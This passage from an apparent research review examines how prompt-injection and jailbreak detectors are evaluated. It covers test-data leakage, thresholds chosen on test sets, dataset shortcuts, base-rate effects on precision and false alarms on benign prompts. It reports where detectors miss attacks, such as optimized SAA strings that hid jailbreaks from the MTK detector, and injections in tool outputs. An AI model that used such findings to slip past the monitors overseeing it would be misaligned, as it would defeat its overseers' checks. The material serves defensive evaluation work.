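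The flags can also miss cases. PIGuard's F1 scores of 0.864 on BIPIA's emails and 0.908 on its tables have no warning flag. In the 2025 blog post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai treated these as tests on unfamiliar data and judged PIGuard effective. But Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in the training data that PIGuard's developers published. Those inputs included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half of BIPIA, along with 31% of its clean emails.

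PIGuard's training data contained none of the attacks in BIPIA's test half, so its developers had followed the usual rule of keeping test data out of training. Even so, the unseen half was hardly a harder test than both halves together. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign inputs, PIGuard caught 97.9% of the injections when Liu used both halves and 95.1% when Liu used only the test half. The attacks in the two halves have the same origin and appear in the same kinds of emails, tables and code answers. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections at the same false-positive rate.

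PIGuard's training data allowed a more direct test of whether training on an attack's text helps a detector catch it. The data included 53 of the 62 attacker instructions from InjecAgent, but only in short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a simulated online shop called τ-bench, so that an agent's tools would return them among other product data. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those that contained one of the nine new ones. Training on an instruction apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it once the surrounding text had changed.

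Horizon-Labs, the best detector in both agent tests, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu found no text from either benchmark's attacks in the training sources that could be checked, but the searches could find only verbatim copies. Horizon-Labs did train on injections inside documents and tool responses, which look much like the test inputs. Only two of the 15 detectors came with enough information for an audit.

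Developers can audit their own detectors more thoroughly. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* that their detector missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian injections, but that at least 27.1% of those injections overlapped with its training data. The overlap they found can't explain the score by itself, because even if all four misses were among the remaining 3,220 or so injections, the detector would have caught 99.9% of those.

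The same detector caught only 88% of the attacks in English translation. The detector with the best English result caught 90% in English and 91% in Russian. Some of the first detector's 12-point drop may reflect the large share of Russian in the training data rather than leakage. The audit only compared texts in the same language, so it would have missed a test attack whose translation was in the training data.

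Some overlap may make little difference. In the same comparison, an Nvidia detector had the highest F1, 0.87, on prompts from the safety dataset Aegis-2.0. Oblakov and colleagues flagged it because its training data overlaps with Aegis-2.0's test data, but several unflagged detectors scored 0.86.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Test data can leak into a detector's score through the choice of threshold, even if the detector never trained on that data. A developer can run the finished detector on the test prompts, try different thresholds and report the best result. The chosen threshold then fits chance features of that sample.

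Fomin's results show how much choosing a detector's threshold on the test data can raise F1, even though the scores it gives each input stay the same. Across all the datasets, F1 was 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.848 at 0.01, the best threshold for those predictions. The best threshold for an individual dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and using it instead of the default would have raised F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by 8 points on deepset's data.

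Careful studies sometimes do a milder version of this. Liu set each detector's threshold on the same benign inputs used to evaluate the detector, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors. The main AgentDojo test had 585 benign inputs, so a 1% false-positive rate allows about six false alarms. The threshold therefore depends on the few benign inputs with the highest scores, and a different sample could easily change it.

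Developers also leak information when they use a test set to decide which version of a detector to keep. Three of the four internal test sets in Oblakov and colleagues' study influenced such decisions, so the team labels them development sets. The team used the fourth only once, after the detector was final.

### Grouped splits and the leakage premium

Random splits separate near-duplicates, and even small groups of them cause extensive leakage. Suppose a tester runs cross-validation with five parts, or folds. Take a test attack from a group of m near-duplicates in a large dataset. Each of the other m − 1 lands in the same fold with a probability of 1/5, so the probability that at least one of them is in the training data is

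1 − (1/5)^(m − 1)

This is 80% for a pair, 96% for a group of three and 99.8% for a group of five.

A grouped split puts each group of examples entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use one to estimate how much leakage adds to their own detector's score. The method would work for any detector that a tester can retrain.

They first link rows that come from the same original prompt, which happens when a program splits a long input. They then link rows whose sets of five-character sequences have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8 or more. Links carry over, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong to one group even if A and C are less alike. Finally, they assign whole groups to folds, keeping the share of attacks in each fold about the same.

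The tester runs cross-validation twice, once with the random split and once with the grouped split, and changes nothing else. The leakage premium is the F1 lost in the switch:

ΔF₁ = F₁(random split) − F₁(grouped split)

If F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.93, for example, the premium would be five points. Balancing the share of attacks across folds matters because F1 depends on that share. An earlier version of the method left this step out, so the difference reflected uneven folds as well as leakage.

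A premium near zero can mean that there was little leakage or that the grouping missed it. The grouping would miss paraphrases, translations and encoded versions of an attack. Goehausen and Sousa point out that if the program finds no groups, the grouped split is just another random split and the premium is uninformative. They define the premium but don't report a value for their own detector, and their headline scores come from the random split.

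A detector's base model may have been pretrained on the test data, and grouping the test data can't fix that. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that popular injection datasets are in the pretraining data of modern language models. One way to avoid the problem is to choose a model older than the test. One of Liu's two judges was a Llama model whose training data ends six months before the release of AgentDojo, so it can't have memorized any of the AgentDojo injections. It caught 55.3% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

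### When recognizing the dataset gives the answer

Even a perfect grouped split leaves prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data. Suppose a developer trains a detector on AdvBench, which contains only attacks, and on benign emails from the energy company Enron. The detector can learn that short requests are attacks and that anything formatted like an email is harmless, without learning what an attack is. This rule will hold for test prompts from the same two sources, but not for an injection in an email.

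Fomin studied this problem with 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, 47% of them attacks. Two datasets consist of attempts to extract a password and use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five only benign prompts, and six both.

Based on the sizes of these datasets, a program given only the name of each prompt's dataset could reach an AUC of about 0.97 by using the share of attacks in that dataset as the prompt's score. If it instead assigned every prompt the more common label in its dataset, it would be wrong on about 10,600 of the 105,034 samples, for an accuracy of about 90%.

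To take this advantage away, Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out testing. For each dataset Dᵢ, Fomin trained a detector f on all the others and tested it on Dᵢ alone:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

Leaving out one dataset at a time comes from research on how well models handle new kinds of data, where testers leave out one domain at a time. The detectors were mainly probes on a language model's activations. With a Llama model, the AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. A benign prompt therefore outscored an attack in about one pair out of 250 in cross-validation, and in about one out of 11 with the dataset left out.

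| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(For the smallest model, the rounded AUCs would give a gap of 16.9.)

Two features of the method affect the size of these gaps, in opposite directions. The leave-one-dataset-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors. If one detector gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each detector ranks its own prompts well, which would exaggerate the gap. But Fomin generally chose the layer of each model that worked best on the left-out datasets. This mild leakage into the stricter test may have made the gaps smaller.

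Six datasets come with official test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy dataset by dataset for the Llama probe.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with whole dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
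| Enron | Business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron row contains no attacks, so its accuracy is the share of emails that the detector did not flag. After training on other Enron emails, the detector flagged 0.8% of the test emails. When trained without any Enron emails, it flagged 17.4%, or about one ordinary business email in six.

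The small gap on deepset's dataset is weak evidence that detectors generalize well to it. The official test set has only 116 prompts, so a 2.5-point gap is about three prompts, and the two accuracies were measured on different prompts. More importantly, the probe was only 80.2% accurate even after training on deepset's training data, so it had little accuracy to lose when that dataset was left out. deepset's own detector reached 99.1% on what was probably the same test set, but it was trained on deepset's data alone, while the probe fit one rule to 18 datasets.

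Single-label datasets can't fully explain the accuracy gaps, because gaps also appear on datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts. They were 18.0 points on Qualifire and 25.4 on jayavibhav, where recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from gives a detector little help in classifying it. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points across five mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% attacks in this collection. The attacks within a mixed dataset probably share features, such as a common opening or a typical length, that a detector can learn but that attacks elsewhere lack.

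Results also varied widely across unfamiliar datasets, so a single average leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both are lists of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. Both probes had near-perfect scores in cross-validation.

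### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin tested whether the datasets are easy to tell apart by training a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, while always naming the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often attach a meaning to such a feature, for example "toxic roleplay". With raw activations from the last layer instead, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

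This proves that the information is available, but not that an attack detector uses it. Fomin's retention metric looks for signs of use. A logistic regression gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be the weight of the same feature after retraining without dataset i. The retention of the feature is the smallest ratio that any left-out dataset produces:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means its importance depends on one dataset, and a negative value means the feature switches from counting toward an attack to counting against one, or the reverse. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset.

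Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on the Llama model were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on attacks as on benign prompts. The other six were clearly more active on attacks, so they would have passed a simple check of which features correlate with attacks.

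A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly recognizes that kind will lose its weight when that dataset is left out of training.

The strongest evidence against blaming the shortcuts for the gap is that average AUC over the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, when Fomin deleted all the shortcut features identified on Llama. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset's data and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Other features evidently carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap, and the measurement of the gap doesn't depend on whether they do.

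### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin also tried seven ways to make the detector rely less on the dataset, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall performance on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't tell the dataset from its internal features | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
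| Weight each sample by 1 / (size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weight each sample by 1 / √(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing an eight-point gap. Fomin tuned the methods reasonably but not exhaustively, so better settings may exist. The first remedy was also unstable, gaining up to 13 points on BIPIA but losing 9 on Mosscap.

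The most revealing failure was removing the 16 directions, which raised performance by 21.4 points on emails from the LLMail-Inject competition but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average), so the loss was not just due to having fewer dimensions. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks. This is plausible because a tool response that contains an instruction is both typical of InjecAgent and a real warning sign.

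### Two released detectors on the same datasets

Fomin ran the second version of Protect AI's detector and a detector from deepset on the same collection with their default thresholds. The probe's figures come from leave-one-dataset-out testing.

| Share flagged | Protect AI | deepset | Llama probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68.0% |
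| Indirect injections | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68.0% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.0% |
| Benign prompts | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

Protect AI's 0% on harmful requests is not much of a failure, because a plain harmful request contains no injection. Its 8% on indirect injections is more serious, because its model card lists 99.94% recall. deepset's detector caught nearly everything, but it also flagged more than four fifths of the benign prompts, which fits its results on NotInject and on README files. Fomin had to flatten multi-turn conversations into plain text with speaker labels. That format may have been absent from both detectors' training data, so their results might be somewhat better on inputs in their usual form.

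### How closely a left-out dataset resembles deployment

A test that leaves out one dataset can still be too easy if a similar dataset stays in the training data. Fomin's probe was right on 71.1% of harmful requests when Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, but on 44.6% when Fomin left out both together. Training on either dataset had helped the probe recognize harmful requests from the other.

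The error can also be in the opposite direction. Accuracy on the LLMail-Inject emails rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing from the training data. Fomin notes that the test may be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets don't represent a system's real traffic. A company whose users write much like the people in the benign datasets might see fewer false alarms than the average, while one that screens invoices or medical notes might see many more.

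In Liu's comparison of 15 released detectors, a detector's rank on one unfamiliar benchmark could be a poor guide to its rank on another. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was only 0.28 between those on AgentDojo and τ-bench, although both imitate agents that read tool outputs, and with 15 detectors a value that low could be due to chance. Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% of those in τ-bench, while Sheltron went from 20.1% to 95.2%.

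## False alarms, thresholds and the rarity of attacks

In most of the test sets described so far, attacks make up at least a quarter of the inputs. A company that screens its customers' messages will usually see a far smaller share, so most of its alarms can be false even if the detector scored 99% in testing.

On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 benign prompts, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs raises 100 alarms, 99 of them real. If the same detector screens a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, it still catches 99 attacks but also flags 9,999 benign inputs, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. It is still 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same inputs.

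| False-positive rate | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.8% |

In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then

real alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × d/f

A test measures d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 99 in the first row. The other factor is the ratio of attacks to benign inputs, which is 1/9,999 here. Multiplying the two gives about one real alarm for every 101 false ones. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would remove about 9,000 false ones.

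Security engineers met this problem long before language models. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with working it out for intrusion detection, and cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations center. The center received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Many of the other alerts were not mistakes, since 27% of all alerts were attack attempts that failed and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason.

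Operators rarely know what share of their inputs are attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible shares. *PIDS-Bench* includes such a calculation for a detector with an F1 of 0.988. If 10% of inputs are attacks, 89% of its alarms are real. This falls to 43% if 1% are attacks and to 7% if 0.1% are.

Published tests seldom show how the rarity of attacks affects a detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they trained had an AUC of 0.879. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, it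 would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. That precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) concluded in *PromptShield* that developers should test injection detectors at false-positive rates well below 1%. They doubted that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. A provider that screens all its traffic also has to let ordinary chat through. The researchers treated this chat as free of injections because users have little reason to attack themselves.

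One benchmark draws its training and test data from different datasets and has about 24,000 test samples. It measures how many attacks each detector catches when its threshold is set to meet each of four target false-positive rates.

| Detector | AUC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8-billion-parameter Llama) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
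| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Protect AI, second version | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

(A zero at 0.05% means that no usable threshold reached the target.)

The best detector missed more than half of the attacks at its strictest setting, even though its AUC of 0.998 suggests a nearly solved problem. If 100 of a million inputs were attacks, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At a 0.05% false positive rate, the detector would catch 48 attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

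Ranking the older detectors by AUC was also misleading. Prompt Guard had a clearly higher AUC than InjecGuard, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. To get Prompt Guard down to that rate, Jacob and colleagues had to raise its threshold from the default of 0.5 to 0.99988. It then detected 12.8% of attacks, compared with the 71% Meta had reported at the same false-positive rate on its own data.

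The test favors the PromptShield detectors because their training attacks use some of the same basic strategies as the test attacks, although with different wording. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, which helped every detector in the table. They later said they should not have done this.

Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes many benign prompts, and the deepset test set has only 56. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 6,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.05%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

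### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

Thresholds are usually set from the scores of benign prompts, on the assumption that these prompts score like those the detector will see in use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026 with a target false-positive rate, or budget, of 5%.

The study tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which indicate how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is likely to refuse. The fourth detector is a linear probe. The baseline was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The study ran all five methods on four open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and on twelve families of published jailbreaks.

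For the first test, they set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, so that about ten exceeded each threshold, a target false-positive rate of 5%. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to that target. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the rate was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

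The probe, GradSafe and perplexity also exceeded the false-alarm budget on ToxicChat with all four models, and HiddenDetect did so with three. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded it. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance could explain false-alarm rates of up to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher.

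Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' prompts, so they produced a threshold that was too low. For MTK and the probe, the lower scores may be partly because their reference data included other Dolly prompts, which these resembled. The small number of prompts was not the cause, because an equally small sample from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false-positive rate. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording also made little difference.

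Long prompts can cause the same failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. In the final test, one probe flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts but 82.1% of very long ones, which combined real coding requests with whole code repositories. That probe relies on the highest token scores, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens offers many more chances of a high score. A simpler probe that averages over all tokens flagged 0.5% of the long benign prompts but missed 99.1% of the long attacks. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 1.2% of the long benign prompts and missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

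Thresholds set on real conversations can carry over well to deployment. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds for three versions of the system at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the three versions refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of requests.

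### What retuning recovers and what it costs

A company can reset the threshold on its own users' prompts, and this fixed the false alarms in Tehabsim and colleagues' first result. When they tried it with ToxicChat, using separate prompts for setting the threshold and for testing, MTK's false-positive rate came back to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

However, the higher threshold let more attacks through. MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe also detected fewer attacks on every model.

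| Model | False-positive rate on ToxicChat before retuning | Probe's detection rate before | Probe's detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The detection rates measured before retuning were therefore never achievable at a 5% false-positive rate on these users' prompts. A developer who used the Dolly threshold to measure detection and also measured false alarms on Dolly would have reported a pair of rates that no real deployment could achieve.

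A 5% budget is also generous, since it allows about 50,000 false alarms per million inputs. With a 1% budget, none of the four detectors averaged a detection rate above 41.6% on any model. The table gives each average detection rate, with the average AUC in brackets.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% (0.935) | 17.4% (0.962) | 16.0% (0.943) | 36.9% (0.912) |
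| GradSafe | 22.0% (0.937) | 20.0% (0.947) | 17.8% (0.786) | 21.3% (0.806) |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% (0.893) | 1.2% (0.591) | 0.8% (0.626) | 26.8% (0.930) |
| Linear probe | 36.3% (0.950) | 41.6% (0.938) | 28.6% (0.881) | 18.8% (0.889) |

Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors by these figures, because they had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

Averages hide the worst cases. One family of attacks, SAA, adds an optimized string of characters to a request. On Llama-3, MTK separated SAA attacks from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.918, but at the 5% budget it caught only 0.2% of them.

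Both numbers can be right. An AUC of 0.918 means that an SAA attack outscored about 92% of benign prompts on average, while the retuned threshold was higher than about 97% of them. If nearly all the attacks score in a narrow band between those two points, AUC is high but the detector catches almost none of them. On Llama-2, most SAA attacks scored in such a narrow band that MTK's detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

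The original SAA prompts all make the same request, but MTK did about as badly on the replacement set with 850 different requests, catching 0.7% on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the added strings, MTK caught more than 90% on both models, so the strings apparently hid the attack from it. The same strings made the attack easy to detect for the perplexity baseline, which caught every original SAA attack on three of the four models even at the 1% budget, although its average over all families was at most 17.1%.

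Such gaps were common. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one sizable jailbreak family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. All the jailbreaks were published, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors. But a missed prompt is not necessarily a successful attack. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

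Retuning is harder still for an operator who has no labels. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on a type of work, such as banking or email, after leaving that work and all its tools out of the training data. One detector's false-positive rate rose to between 50% and 72%. They then used 200 unlabeled sessions to reset the thresholds so that the detectors flagged the same share of sessions as in the original test. This lowered that detector's false-positive rate only to between 22% and 31%. Another detector's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27% in a later analysis that assumed attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions.

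### How the reference prompts change the result

A threshold is not the only part of a detector that depends on a particular sample. MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it lists the references from nearest to farthest and calculates the average position of the k nearest benign ones. If mⱼ malicious references come ahead of the j-th nearest benign one, the average is

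r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ mⱼ

For example, if the three nearest benign references are in positions 1, 2 and 4, then r = (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 7/3. Another algorithm, an isolation forest, scores how unusual the sequence of these averages is across the layers. MTK therefore detects unusual patterns rather than closeness to malicious prompts. On three of the models, SAA attacks had fewer malicious references ahead of the benign ones than ordinary prompts did.

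The developers' release fixes a random seed for each model, which determines which references and test attacks the program draws and how it builds the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each released seed with others by average AUC. The released seed ranked second among 50 runs on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. If the developers had picked the seeds without regard to the results, the chance that all four would rank in the top two would be about one in 390,000. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds.

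Average AUC varied little between seeds, but detection rates for individual attack families varied widely. On Mistral, MTK detected 100% of SAA attacks with the released seed, 30.3% with the median seed and none with the worst. Redrawing only the reference prompts, with the same test attacks and isolation forest, also gave detection rates from 0% to 100%.

To test cause and effect, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts shaped like SAA attacks that were not in the test. For comparison, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to the 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three sets of references.

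| Model | SAA detected, ordinary replacements | SAA detected, SAA-like replacements | Other families, ordinary | Other families, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, a developer could fix the SAA problem completely by adding examples, but detection of the other attack families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, the same fix didn't help with SAA and reduced detection of the other families by more than three quarters. A developer who retested only SAA would not notice such a loss.

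### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Some benign prompts score so high that a detector would flag them at any sensible threshold. In 2024, *InjecGuard* traced many of these false alarms to individual words. For example, Protect AI's second detector flagged a harmless question about ignoring a warning in code, with most of its attention on the word "ignore".

To build the NotInject dataset, the researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three human raters removed words that had no real connection to attacks, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing these trigger words, 113 with one, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

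Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of these sentences, deepset's detector 94.7% and the second version of Protect AI's 43.4%. *InjecGuard* compares the last result to random guessing, but that is a poor baseline for a dataset with no attacks, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 100% accurate. The figures also depend on the set-up, and Mozilla.ai later measured 70.5% for deepset's detector.

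Newer classifiers do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the general safety classifiers ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences. Qwen3Guard flagged none of those with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But a classifier with few false alarms on NotInject can still miss most attacks. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 0.3% of the sentences in the 2024 test but caught only 28% of the attacks.

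The InjecGuard detector's false alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7% after its developers retrained it on 1,000 harmless sentences. GPT-4o-mini wrote these sentences using words and word fragments that an earlier version of the detector had flagged even when they appeared alone. The test sentences came from the same model and also used one to three trigger words, so the improvement may not fully carry over to what people write.

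*PIDS-Bench*, from September 2026, suggests that false alarms are a serious concern. Its researchers trained three detectors and tested them on two sets of benign prompts about security, instructions and related topics. They wrote the 600 prompts in one set themselves and took the 872 in the other from three public collections of conversations and instructions, keeping only prompts on those topics.

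The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test data, where it flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts. It flagged 31.4% of the 872 public prompts and 48.1% of the 600 written ones. A second detector, based on DistilBERT, had an F1 of 0.983 and flagged 46.1% of the public prompts. Both sets are stress tests made to expose false alarms, and *PIDS-Bench* warns against treating the results as the share of users a company would wrongly block. The rate in use would depend on how often people write about such subjects, which they might do constantly in a tool for software developers.

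Bad labels can't explain the result, because two people independently checked 200 of the stress prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were benign. The prompts' vocabulary seems to cause much of the false alarm problem. A simple list of suspicious words and phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the stress prompts.

The researchers then looked for a threshold that would keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and trained each detector five times with different random seeds. No threshold met both targets in any run. The lowest false-positive rates with F1 at 0.95 or higher averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for a classifier based on word frequencies.

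In one DeBERTa run, the detector wrongly gave 32.1% of all the stress prompts a score of 0.9 or higher, and it gave 62.8% a score of 0.1 or lower. A threshold high enough to let the wrongly flagged prompts through would also let through many attacks. Rescaling the scores to make them better calibrated did not help, because it keeps the prompts in the same order.

Retraining substantially reduced false positives on only one kind of prompt. The researchers added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data, written in much the same way as their own 600 test prompts. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on those test prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Adding fewer examples made no consistent difference. The researchers did not try adding examples that resemble the public prompts, which might work better.

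The share of public prompts flagged also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. The test included only 68 Dolly prompts, and the training data contained paraphrases of other Dolly prompts. Still, the difference matches what Tehabsim and colleagues found when they set thresholds on Dolly.

### Making false alarms cheaper

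If no threshold gives both few false alarms and good detection, an operator can try to make each false alarm less disruptive. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only at important decisions, such as a large money transfer, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. An extra phone call before such a transfer also disrupts people less than a blocked message.

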